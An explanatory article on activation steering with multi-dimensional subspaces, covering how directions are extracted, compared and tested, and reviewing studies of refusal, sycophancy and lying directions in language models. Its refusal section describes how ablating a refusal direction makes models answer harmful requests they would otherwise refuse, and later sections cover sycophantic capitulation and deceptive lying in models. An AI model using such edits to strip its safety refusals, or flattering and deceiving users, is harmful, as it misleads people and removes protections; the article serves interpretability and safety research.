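# Steering Language Models with Several Directions at Once: How Steering Subspaces Are Built, Sized and Tested

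## What is a steering subspace?

Activation steering methods change what a language model writes by editing numbers inside the model while it runs. The weights learned in training stay the same, so an operator can switch the edit on for one conversation and off for the next. The simplest methods push the model's internal state along a single direction to get more of some behaviour, and the opposite way to get less. A steering subspace extends this to several directions. It consists of all the combinations of k directions, and k is its dimension (many papers call it the rank).

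Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user regardless of the facts. It is a convenient example because researchers have steered it both with one direction and with a hundred.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, which is a vector (a list of numbers) with hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

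The activations at successive layers are stages of one running total. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this total as the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, the vector that the model looks up for that token, and each layer reads the stream and adds its own output to it. A layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. If r₅ is the stream after layer 5, then

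r₅ = r₄ + (output of attention in layer 5) + (output of the feed-forward network in layer 5)

This additive design makes steering possible because a vector that an experimenter adds at one layer stays in the stream and reaches every later layer, unless one of them cancels it. Elhage and colleagues point out that the design also means one could rotate the whole space, along with the matrices that read and write it, without changing the model's behaviour. A single entry of the vector therefore need not stand for anything, so researchers look for directions, which are weighted combinations of all the entries.

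### Contrastive pairs and the difference of means

Finding a direction for a behaviour takes examples with the behaviour and examples without it. A contrastive pair is two texts that differ in whether they show the behaviour and, ideally, in nothing else. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, made such pairs from multiple-choice questions. Both texts in a pair contain the same question. One ends with the letter of the sycophantic answer, the other with the letter of its opposite. The researchers recorded the activation at the answer letter, subtracted within each pair, and averaged over all n pairs:

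v = (1/n) · [(h₁⁺ − h₁⁻) + (h₂⁺ − h₂⁻) + … + (hₙ⁺ − hₙ⁻)]

Here h₁⁺ is the activation for the sycophantic text in the first pair, and h₁⁻ is the activation for the other text. The result is the difference of means, the most common steering vector. Subtracting largely removes what the two texts in a pair share, such as the topic, and averaging over the pairs tends to cancel differences specific to individual pairs. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) introduced a slightly earlier method, Activation Addition, which took its vector from a single pair of prompts and so kept the differences specific to that pair.

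Averaging cannot remove a difference that all the pairs share. If the sycophantic answer were always (A), the vector would partly represent the letter A. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by reordering the options. Both prompts in a pair state the user's opinion and end with "Answer: (A)". In one prompt, option A is the answer the user favours, and in the other it is the answer the model gives when nobody has stated an opinion.

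### Adding a direction and removing one

Additive steering puts the vector back into the stream on new text:

h′ = h + αv

The number α is the steering strength, and a negative α steers in the opposite direction. Panickssery and colleagues told Llama 2 that people should eat only dessert and asked what it thought. The model called this a great idea with α = 2, but with α = −2 it declined to recommend the diet and mentioned sugar, calories and fat.

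The strength α needs tuning. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves for a simplified model that as α grows, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls, and reports the same pattern in real language models. In the simplified model, tokens that belong to the target concept peak later than the others. This leaves a middle range in which steering works and the text stays coherent (readable and on topic). Beyond that range, the model's predictions concentrate on a few tokens.

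Ablation removes a direction from the activation. First scale v to length 1. The dot product v·h (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results) measures how far h extends along v, and ablation subtracts exactly that much:

h′ = h − (v·h)v = (I − P)h

P is the projection matrix, which keeps only the part of a vector that lies along v, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. For example, take an activation with two entries, h = (3, 4), and the direction v = (1, 0). Additive steering with strength −2 gives (1, 4). Ablation gives (0, 4) whatever the first entry is. Subtracting a sycophancy vector therefore shifts every activation by the same amount, possibly past zero and into the opposite behaviour, while ablating it has no effect on an activation that has nothing along v. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Steering Dimensionality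 of Refusal in Language Models* that adding and ablating a direction also test different claims. If adding the direction brings out the behaviour, the direction is sufficient for it, whereas if ablating the direction suppresses the behaviour, that is evidence that the direction is necessary.

Both edits extend to k directions. Additive steering becomes

h′ = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₖvₖ

with a separate strength for each direction. If v₁ governs agreement with false claims and v₂ governs flattery, an operator can set α₁ = −2 and leave α₂ at zero. The price is that there are now k strengths to tune.

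Ablation keeps the form (I − P)h, but P now keeps whatever part of h lies anywhere in the subspace. With the k directions as the rows of a matrix V,

P = Vᵀ(VVᵀ)⁻¹V

Wang and colleagues use a pseudoinverse in place of the inverse, which also covers redundant directions. The middle factor corrects for directions that are not perpendicular to each other. When they are perpendicular and have length 1, it disappears and P = VᵀV. Without the correction, ablating non-perpendicular directions one after another can put back part of what was removed. For example, ablating the direction (1, 0) from the toy activation (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). Ablating the diagonal direction (1, 1), scaled to length 1, from that result gives (−2, 2), which again has a component along (1, 0). Ablating the two directions together leaves (0, 0), because they span the whole plane.

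### Finding directions and comparing them

Cosine similarity is the standard measure of how closely two directions align. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) used it in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* to compare the directions for sycophantic agreement (the model repeats a user's false claim although it knows the right answer) and genuine agreement (the claim is true). In Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in the early layers and about 0.07 by layer 25. The early layers seem to represent agreement in general, and the model separates the two kinds later.

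A low cosine on its own is limited evidence, because almost any two unrelated vectors are close to perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that this observation weakened some earlier claims that distinct concepts have perpendicular directions. In the sycophancy case, the drop from 0.99 is more informative than the 0.07 itself.

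Principal component analysis (PCA) and singular value decomposition (SVD) both take a table of vectors, such as the n differences from n contrastive pairs, and return perpendicular directions in order of importance. PCA subtracts the average row, then finds the direction along which the rows spread out most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread perpendicular to that one, and so on. SVD factors the table, written as a matrix X, into UΣVᵀ. The rows of Vᵀ are the directions, and the diagonal entries of Σ measure how strongly the data lies along each. PCA is equivalent to subtracting the average row and then applying SVD.

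Subtracting the mean can change the result a good deal. If every contrastive pair gave exactly the same difference, SVD would return that difference as its leading direction, but PCA would find no direction because nothing varies. Applied to raw differences, PCA captures how they vary from pair to pair and discards their average, which is what the difference of means keeps. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, flip the sign of every other difference when they extract functions such as honesty. This brings the average close to zero, so subtracting it does little harm. Keeping the top k directions from either method gives a k-dimensional subspace, though there are other ways to get one.

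Comparing two subspaces takes more than one cosine. The usual route goes through principal angles, which *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) sets out step by step. Choose one unit vector in each subspace so that the angle between them is as small as possible; that angle is θ₁. Then choose again, using only vectors perpendicular to those already chosen, to get θ₂, and continue until the smaller subspace has no directions left. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, define overlap as the mean squared cosine of these angles:

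overlap = (1/k) · (cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θₖ)

where k is the dimension of the smaller subspace. An overlap of 0 means that the subspaces are perpendicular. For subspaces of equal dimension, 1 means that they coincide; otherwise, as *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) notes, it means that the larger one contains the smaller. The same score equals (1/k) times the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the product of the two projection matrices, so it does not depend on which vectors one picks to describe each subspace. For two single directions it is just the squared cosine.

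A floor and a wall are two planes in three dimensions that meet at a right angle and share one axis. The shared axis gives θ₁ = 0° and a squared cosine of 1. The directions perpendicular to that axis, one in each plane, are at right angles to each other, so θ₂ = 90° and its squared cosine is 0. The overlap is (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2. If the wall leaned until it made an angle of 60° with the floor, the overlap would rise to (1 + 1/4)/2 = 0.625.

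Whether an overlap of 1/2 is large depends on the size of the space. Two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space overlap by k/d on average. For planes in three dimensions that is 2/3, so the floor and the wall overlap less than two random planes do on average. Random subspaces overlap much less in real activation spaces, which have far more dimensions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) extracted four-dimensional subspaces from a model with 5,120-dimensional activations, using texts that the model processed as coming from either a reckless or a careful speaker. Random subspaces of that size would overlap by 4/5,120 on average, or about 0.0008. The subspaces from four unrelated topics overlapped by 0.513 on average, about 650 times as much.

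### From one direction to several

Lee and colleagues trace the idea that directions carry meaning to work on word vectors in 2013, when researchers found that subtracting "queen" from "king" gives roughly the same vector as subtracting "woman" from "man". The modern version, the linear representation hypothesis, holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Researchers turned this idea into a practical method in 2023. Activation Addition appeared in August. In October, Zou and colleagues set out representation engineering, a programme for studying and controlling a model's representations rather than its neurons or circuits. Their toolkit already included both adding a direction and projecting it out. Contrastive activation addition followed in December, with tests on seven behaviours. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy,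 Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, reviewed more than 130 papers and found that the methods first identify how the model represents a concept, then use that to control it.

The strong form of the hypothesis, that all features are linear directions, is false. Lee and colleagues collect counterexamples, including the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weaker claim that some features are directions is hard to refute, and much steering research takes it as a working assumption. Using a subspace requires a somewhat weaker assumption, because a plane can contain a circle that would not fit on a line. However, adding a fixed vector would still push an activation off the circle instead of around it.

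Several directions can be useful for two reasons. First, a single behaviour may have more than one direction. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that they could steer sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise independently, so a vector built only from agreement pairs may not change the praise. Second, several directions make it possible to steer several behaviours together, for instance to reduce sycophancy and make answers more formal without changing refusals. Wehner and colleagues list steering of multiple concepts among the things that must improve before the method is usable in practice.

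The two aims call for different tests. If all k directions serve one behaviour, tests need to measure whether the last direction adds any control beyond what the others give. If each direction serves its own behaviour, tests need to measure side effects, which are changes in a behaviour that the intervention did not target. Which case applies depends partly on how behaviours are labelled. For example, using one vector for agreement and another for praise can be described as steering a single behaviour, sycophancy, or as multi-behaviour steering.

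### Moving, removing and filtering

A subspace, once found, has three uses. The most direct is to move activations within it, either by adding k vectors, each with its own strength, or by stretching the activations. To stretch an activation, Chen and colleagues subtract an average from it, split the remainder into the part inside a sycophancy–honesty subspace and the part outside, multiply the inside part by β² and the outside part by β, and add the average back. At β = 1 nothing changes, and above 1 the inside part gains weight relative to the rest. In their three models, larger values of β made answers more honest and smaller values made them more sycophantic. Stretching acts equally on both ends of an axis, so the geometry does not explain why larger values favor honesty. Chen and colleagues report the effect without claiming a mechanism.

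A subspace can also be ablated, which means removing it from h by computing (I − P)h. Sharma and colleagues remove the subspace of one behaviour and measure what happens to others. Ablation removes the behaviour along with anything else the model represents in that subspace, and each added dimension removes more.

The remaining use leaves the activations alone and cleans the steering vector. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, start from a difference δ between the average activation for the target behaviour and the average over all the behaviours in their data. Such a difference can carry baggage. If most of the sycophantic examples happen to be about politics, δ points partly towards politics, and adding it will drag politics into the text. They therefore look for a subspace in which the target varies much and the other behaviours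 little, and keep only the part of δ inside it:

v = Pδ

They then add v, scaled by a strength, as they would any single steering vector. Here the part that P picks out is kept, whereas in ablation it is removed. To test the filter, Xenos and colleagues drew about 90% of their examples from one topic. The unfiltered vector had a cosine of 0.849 with that topic's direction, and the filtered one had a cosine of 0.071.

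The number of dimensions means something different in each use. Xenos and colleagues report good results with a 32-dimensional filter, but they push the model along only one direction. Chen and colleagues stretch subspaces of 100 or 150 dimensions, and their edit acts on all of those dimensions.

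## Do refusal, honesty and sycophancy each have one direction or several?

Researchers first made a strong case for a single direction when studying refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the mean activation on harmless instructions from the mean on harmful ones. Adding the resulting vector made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, the steered Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Ablating the direction made the models answer harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. The direction was thus both sufficient and necessary for refusal by the two tests that Wang and colleagues distinguish.

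Passing both tests doesn't show that a direction is the only one that can. The contrast between harmful and harmless instructions also doesn't establish what the direction represents, because the model refuses the harmful instructions and the direction could reflect either the harm or the refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger", and they regard the result as an existence proof.

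In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. Steering along the harmfulness direction can lead a model to treat harmless instructions as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction tends to make the model refuse without reversing its judgement of whether the request is harmful. They add that a model may internally judge an instruction to be harmless and still refuse it. *HARC* (2026) builds on this finding with a fine-tuning method that ties the two directions together to make models safer.

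### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for whole regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. They describe such a region as a concept cone. It starts from k perpendicular vectors of length 1 and contains all their combinations with non-negative weights, apart from the zero vector:

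r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₖbₖ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0

Every direction in the cone should make refusal more likely when more of it is added, and ablating it should suppress refusals of harmful requests without changing responses to harmless ones.

A cone is much smaller than the subspace that the same vectors span. With b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the subspace is the whole plane, but the cone is only the quarter where neither entry is negative. The subspace also contains (−1, 0), the opposite of b₁, which makes refusal less likely when added, and (1, −1), which pushes towards refusal along one axis and away from it along the other. In k dimensions, the cone covers 1/2ᵏ of the directions in the subspace, or one in 32 for k = 5. Ablating a direction or its opposite removes the same component. But (1, −1) lies outside both the cone and its mirror image, so ablating it is not guaranteed to affect refusal.

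Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. As the dimension rose, more of the sampled directions had weak effects, and this happened sooner in small models. They suggest this may be because a larger activation space has room for more distinct refusal directions. Activations have 5,120 entries in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion one. The figure of five describes how far they could widen the region of working directions, which is a different question from how many dimensions an operator needs. On the second question, Wang and colleagues found that one dimension is enough for safety refusals, while five are too few for refusals in general.

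The vectors that span a cone are perpendicular, but their effects may still be linked. If r and v are perpendicular, ablating v leaves the component along r unchanged:

r·(h − (v·h)v) = r·h − (v·h)(r·v) = r·h

This holds at the point of the edit, but later layers apply non-linear operations to the edited activation, so their outputs may have a different component along r. Wollschläger and colleagues tested this with the difference-of-means direction and a second refusal direction perpendicular to it. Ablating either one weakened the other in later layers.

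They therefore propose a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions are independent if ablating either one leaves the cosine between the activation and the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions came close to this criterion and still controlled refusal, although each additional one was weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several of them together had a larger effect than ablating one, but combining difference-of-means vectors from different layers brought no gain. This is fair evidence that refusal involves more than one mechanism. However, they checked independence only at the last token of harmful prompts. They also trained all the directions on the same target responses, which they say may limit how distinct the mechanisms are.

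### Different kinds of refusal

Models also refuse for reasons that have nothing to do with harm. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of refusal. Some concerned safety, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others concerned requests the model cannot fulfil, requests that treat it as human, incomplete questions, and harmless requests it refuses by mistake. They computed a difference-of-means direction for each kind. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. The directions formed two clusters, one for safety and content policy and one for limited capability and missing information.

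The cosines are hard to interpret on their own because ten of the 11 directions use the same pool of harmless prompts as their baseline. Subtracting the same average c from two other averages, a and b, makes the results more alike. If a, b and c are perpendicular to each other and equally long, a − c and b − c have a cosine of 0.5. So a typical cosine of 0.5 is weak evidence that the directions share a refusal component. The clusters are more informative, because a shared baseline alone would not group the directions by type of refusal.

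Steering gave clearer evidence that the directions share something. Joad and colleagues used 200 test prompts, half of which called for a refusal, and chose them so that the unsteered model refused 50% of each half. Adding any of the 11 directions raised both correct refusals and over-refusal, meaning refusal of harmless requests. At the reported strength, Gemma refused 92–100% of the prompts that called for refusal and 93–100% of the harmless ones, whichever direction the researchers added. Differences between directions are hard to detect when a model refuses almost everything. The researchers also tested weaker steering and report the same overall trade-off, though the directions for non-safety refusals took effect slightly more gradually.

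The directions differed more in the wording they produced. The direction built from requests that treat the model as human produced replies stressing that it is not human. The direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and some of the safety directions produced moral judgements or professional disclaimers.

To explain this pattern, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express an activation as a combination of a few active features from a large set, each with its own direction. They looked for features that are active more often when the model correctly refuses than when it correctly answers. They found a small group shared by all the kinds of refusal and a larger group specific to one or a few kinds. On this account, each steering vector combines the shared features with its own specific ones. Steering strongly along any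 of these vectors changes the shared features, which makes the model refuse, while the specific features shape what it says.

The feature analysis fits Gemma better than Llama 3 8B. For crime-related refusals in Llama, a direction built from the top ten features made the model refuse 98% of harmless prompts but only 59% of those that called for refusal. The difference-of-means direction for the same category made it refuse 100% of both. Ablating directions also revealed differences that adding them had not. With the safety direction removed, the models still refused roughly 30–50% of the prompts in the non-safety groups.

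Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, avoided the shared baseline by giving each steering vector its own answerable prompts. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts, with the same topic and format within each set. Each set contains a prompt about something the model cannot know, such as a fictional person, a prompt asking for something unsafe, and an answerable counterpart to each. In six models, the cosine between the two steering vectors was 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they aligned best. The researchers also split each direction into a common part of length 0.92–0.95 and a specific part of length 0.32–0.39. These lengths add no evidence beyond the cosine, because for two unit vectors with cosine c they are always √((1 + c)/2) and √((1 − c)/2).

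In a transfer test, Son and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read activations, to tell refusal prompts from their counterparts. Probes trained on safety refusals reached 80–86% accuracy on knowledge refusals. Accuracy for the reverse transfer, from knowledge to safety refusals, was only 58–63%, where guessing would give 50%. The cosine between two vectors is the same in either order, so it cannot reveal this asymmetry. They conclude that a shared mechanism commits the model to refusing, and that later layers specify the reason.

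The single refusal direction from 2024 can control refusal, but it doesn't fully describe what the model represents. One vector can make a model refuse almost anything, but other vectors can too, and they differ in which refusals they account for and in how the model words them.

### Agreement, praise and giving in

Sycophancy separates more clearly into different directions. As described above, Vennemeyer and colleagues could distinguish sycophantic agreement from genuine agreement in the middle layers. The direction for praise had a cosine below 0.2 with either kind of agreement at every layer of Qwen3-30B.

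They measured how selectively each direction steers by comparing the change in the target behaviour with the larger of the changes in the other two behaviours. The table gives both figures in percentage points, averaged over all layers.

| Behaviour steered | Qwen3-30B: target / other | Qwen3-4B: target / other | Llama-3.1-8B: target / other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.63 / 1.02 | 10.40 / 1.51 | 7.09 / 0.55 |
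| Genuine agreement | 8.67 / 0.40 | 4.13 / 0.24 | 7.55 / 2.20 |
| Praise | 9.34 / 0.42 | 3.86 / 0.00 | 38.75 / 7.89 |

The averages include layers where steering does little. Vennemeyer and colleagues call a layer selective if steering there moves the target behaviour by at least 3 points and at least three times as much as the other behaviours. Between 11% and 63% of layers were selective, depending on the model and the behaviour.

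The experiment's design makes sycophantic and genuine agreement look more separable than the results can establish. The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, so before steering it agreed with nearly every true claim and almost no false ones. If the model had only one direction for agreement in general, adding that direction would raise sycophantic agreement from near zero but could hardly raise genuine agreement, which was already near its maximum. Subtracting it would lower genuine agreement and leave sycophantic agreement near zero, so both results would look selective. The comparison with praise is less affected by this problem.

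On a harder dataset of questions about common misconceptions, without the filter for what the model knows, Qwen3-30B went along with the user's misinformation in 49.8% of its answers before steering, so steering could raise or lower that rate. The direction for sycophantic agreement still changed that behaviour 4.5 times as much as it changed the others. For genuine agreement, the ratio was 2.9. The behaviours were still separable, but much less cleanly than on the simpler questions.

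Vennemeyer and colleagues also used SYCON-Bench, a set of conversations in which a user keeps pressing a false belief over several turns. Steering towards sycophantic agreement made the model give way 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 turns for the genuine-agreement vector. The two vectors had more similar effects on the number of times the model changed its position, increasing it by 0.14 and 0.10. Neither vector affected praise. These effects are small in conversations of about five turns, and only the first measure separates the vectors well. Because the researchers built new vectors from SYCON-Bench responses for this test, it shows that the distinction appears in multi-turn data, but not whether a vector built from simple questions would work there.

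Agreement and praise can be separate behaviours even though earlier researchers steered sycophancy with one vector. Vennemeyer and colleagues argue that a difference of means built from mixed examples overlaps with each of the underlying directions, so it can move agreement and praise together.

Other researchers use "sycophancy" to mean that a model retracts a correct answer when the user objects. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, trained probes to detect such retractions in Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B. A probe on Gemma's residual stream reached 99.6% accuracy at its best layer, but steering along the probe's direction barely changed the share of correct answers that Gemma retracted, from 40.7% to 41.2%. In Llama, steering reduced the share from 51.7% to 44.2%, but adding random vectors elsewhere in the model lowered it to between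 42.7% and 44.7%.

Each attention layer consists of several parallel units called heads. Steering a small set of heads in the middle layers worked better than steering the residual stream, lowering the rates to 34.4% in Gemma and 25.0% in Llama. These heads attend strongly to the user's objection and to the model's apologetic reply. Genadi and colleagues suggest that the objection influences the new answer through these heads, and that steering them interrupts this influence.

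The labelled dialogues include the model's second answer, which often opens with an apology when the model gives in. A probe that reads this answer could score well from the wording alone, which may partly explain the high probe accuracy. These results also do not directly contradict those of Vennemeyer and colleagues, who successfully steered the residual stream using differences of means and, in most tests, a claim stated at the outset.

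Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, tested whether a difference of means could predict, before the reply begins, which answers a model would change when challenged. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions and challenged the answers in four ways, from "Are you sure?" to an appeal to the user's feelings. The models abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in 41.8% and 43.1% of cases.

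When the researchers used the full sample and scored the direction on questions held out from its calculation, the best AUROC was 0.582 in Qwen and 0.548 in Llama, below the minimum of 0.70 they had set for a usable direction. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An earlier pilot with 52 conversations had reached 0.81, but the researchers had scored the direction on the same conversations they used to build it. With 1,536 dimensions and only 52 examples, a difference of means can separate almost any labelling of its own data. The same procedure detected whether a prompt contained an objection with an AUROC of 1.0 in both models, so the method could find a strong signal.

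Aamir and Bin Adil caution that larger models might have such a direction, and that the signal might lie in attention heads or in a subspace of several dimensions. They did not try steering with the direction they found because it had failed their test. Their comparison may also be noisy. The models always chose the most likely next token, so a model could change its answer in one version of a question and keep it in another only when the wording of the challenge differed. Qwen gave in more often to "Are you sure?" than to the emotional appeal, and Llama did the reverse.

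### Truth, lies and instructions to lie

There is less evidence on honesty, especially for steering, because many studies read activations without editing them. The subject also includes separate questions about whether a statement is true, whether a model is lying because a prompt told it to, and whether it is deceiving without being told to.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes in Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of true and false statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But these probes were close to chance (AUROC about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to match a user who claims expertise. They also failed when the prompt asked the model to play a dishonest person, in which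 case a true statement broke the instruction and so counted as the lie.

A probe trained on all the data together nevertheless did well everywhere. So when a probe trained on one kind of data fails on another, the model may still have a common direction that the training missed. After removing the more general directions, the researchers also found others that identified truth accurately in one domain but were near chance in the rest. They conclude that general and specific truth directions coexist, with partly shared ones in between.

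Two directions that look nearly perpendicular can still behave alike on real text, because the ordinary cosine counts all dimensions equally, while activations vary mostly along a small number of them. Ying and colleagues weighted the dimensions by how much the test data varied along them. The weighted cosine between two probes explained 98% of the variation in how well they transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

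Models seem to represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, probes trained on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 before this stage and 0.62 after it. Genadi and colleagues found a compatible result in Gemma, where steering attention heads along a truthfulness direction made answers more accurate but did little to stop the model from retracting them under pressure. This direction was slightly opposed to the sycophancy direction, with an average cosine of −0.22.

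General directions worked less well than domain-specific ones when Ying and colleagues used them for steering. In Llama 8B, domain-specific directions raised the ratio of the probability of a correct answer to that of a wrong one by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered it by about 7%. Both effects are small. The test used factual questions, which favours directions built from factual statements, and it did not measure whether the model would lie.

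When a prompt instructs a model to lie, the model's activations carry information about the answer it is about to give. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, could read the instructed "true" or "false" answer from intermediate activations under both honest and deceptive instructions. They did not test whether changing those activations would change the answer.

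*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared lies that Llama 3.1 70B told on instruction with lies it told because the scenario gave it an incentive. The directions for the two kinds of lie, computed over the model's responses, had a cosine similarity of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, against 0.011 by chance. Steering also carried over from one setting to the other. Subtracting the instructed-omission vector lowered the average omission score in the incentive scenarios from 49.7 to 17.4 out of 100, compared with 14.0 for the vector built from those scenarios.

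Transfer was less even for fabrication. In the incentive scenarios, adding the instructed vector raised the fabrication score from 6.2 to 84.8, whereas the vector from those scenarios raised it only to 45.9. Luikham suggests that explicit instructions leave a stronger trace in the activations, which would make the steering vector stronger. However, probes trained on spontaneous lies transferred better than probes trained on instructed lies.

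The best steering vectors came from the last token of the prompt. At that position, the instructed and spontaneous directions were almost perpendicular, with cosines of 0.052 for fabrication and 0.008 for omission, yet each could change behaviour in the other's setting. Luikham measured the cosines at a later layer than those used for steering, so the steering vectors may have been more alike than the measured directions. The experiment covers one model, and another language model wrote the scenarios.

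## How is a subspace extracted for one behaviour?

Most of the directions in the studies above came from a difference of means, which averages the contrastive pairs into a single vector. To get several directions from the same pairs, researchers keep the difference for each pair and look for structure among those differences.

### From contrastive pairs to k directions

Wang and colleagues describe the procedure in general terms. For each of n contrastive pairs, they record the activation at the last token of both texts and subtract:

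Δᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻

They then stack the differences as the rows of a difference matrix X. With 200 pairs and activations of 4,096 entries, X has 200 rows and 4,096 columns. Averaging the rows gives the ordinary steering vector. To get k directions, they apply SVD, PCA or k-means clustering to X.

With SVD and PCA, the first k directions span the subspace. K-means sorts the differences into k groups. It starts from k initial centres, assigns each difference to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The k final centres are the directions. With k = 1, the single group's centre is the difference of means.

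The methods can give different results even on very simple data. Suppose four contrastive pairs give the differences (3, 1), (3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, −1). The first entry is the same in all four while the second varies, so the first is the better candidate for the behaviour.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | (3, 0) |
| SVD, first direction | (1, 0) |
| PCA, first direction | (0, 1) |
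| K-means, k = 2 | (3, 1) and (3, −1) |

PCA misses the shared part entirely. To see why, take any direction u of length 1 and let Δ̄ be the average difference. Then

average of (u·Δᵢ)² = (u·Δ̄)² + variance of u·Δᵢ

The first term on the right measures what the pairs have in common along u, and the second measures how much they vary. SVD finds the direction with the largest total. Centring sets the first term to zero, so PCA finds the direction with the largest variance. In the example, (1, 0) scores 9 + 0 and (0, 1) scores 0 + 1. When all the differences are identical, PCA finds nothing because the variance is zero in every direction.

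SVD can also fail when the pairs vary a lot. With differences of (1, 3), (1, 3), (1, −3) and (1, −3), the shared direction scores 1 and the varying direction scores 9, so SVD ranks the varying direction first.

The sign flips that Zou and colleagues use make PCA behave like SVD, because they remove most of the average but leave (u·Δᵢ)² unchanged. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) uses a variant that draws each sign at random. Neither SVD nor PCA distinguishes v from −v, so someone has to choose the sign, for instance by checking which way the difference of means points.

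Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compared PCA with the difference of means on seven behaviours in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. On two-option questions, the model picked the intended answer 75% of the time on average when steered with the difference of means, and 53% when steered with the first principal component of the differences. They describe PCA without sign flips, so the result is mainly evidence about centring and weaker evidence about the method as Zou and colleagues use it.

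Unlike SVD and PCA, k-means generally produces directions that are not perpendicular, so projecting onto their subspace requires the correction factor given earlier. Moving from k = 2 to k = 3 can also change all the k-means centres, whereas SVD and PCA keep their existing directions and add one. *IDEEA* (2026) also builds several directions from clusters of activations, but it applies only one to each input, for example the one from the cluster nearest the current activation.

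Pairing the positive and negative texts differently changes the rows of X, and therefore the results of SVD, PCA and k-means, but not the difference of means. Zou and colleagues report that PCA can work better when the two texts in a pair differ only in the target. Wang and colleagues therefore studied refusal in general contexts by pairing a refusal with a helpful answer to the same harmless question.

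### Unwanted content in a direction

Careful pairing does not remove every unwanted difference between positive and negative prompts. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) points out that they often also differ in length, syntax, wording, answer format or the way they frame the task. These differences are confounds, meaning that they accompany the behaviour in the examples without being part of it. Im and Li prove that the difference of means is the single vector that brings the negative activations closest to their positive partners, measured by average squared distance. This vector includes the effects of confounds too. If the positive texts are longer, for example, it also moves activations towards those of longer texts.

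Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied a small Llama model that answered "entailment" to every question in a logic test, including those where the right answer was "contradiction". They subtracted the average activation for failures from the average for successes. Adding the resulting vector on the question types that the model got wrong raised accuracy there to 100%. But on questions that the model had already answered with 99.6% accuracy, the same vector cut accuracy to 40.4%, because the model now gave false "contradiction" answers. The vector had captured the label, because successes and failures were associated with different labels. A vector from PCA cut accuracy on the same questions to 44.2%.

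Extracting more directions from the same data does not solve this. SVD and PCA rank directions by size, and a large difference in topic can rank above a small difference in behaviour.

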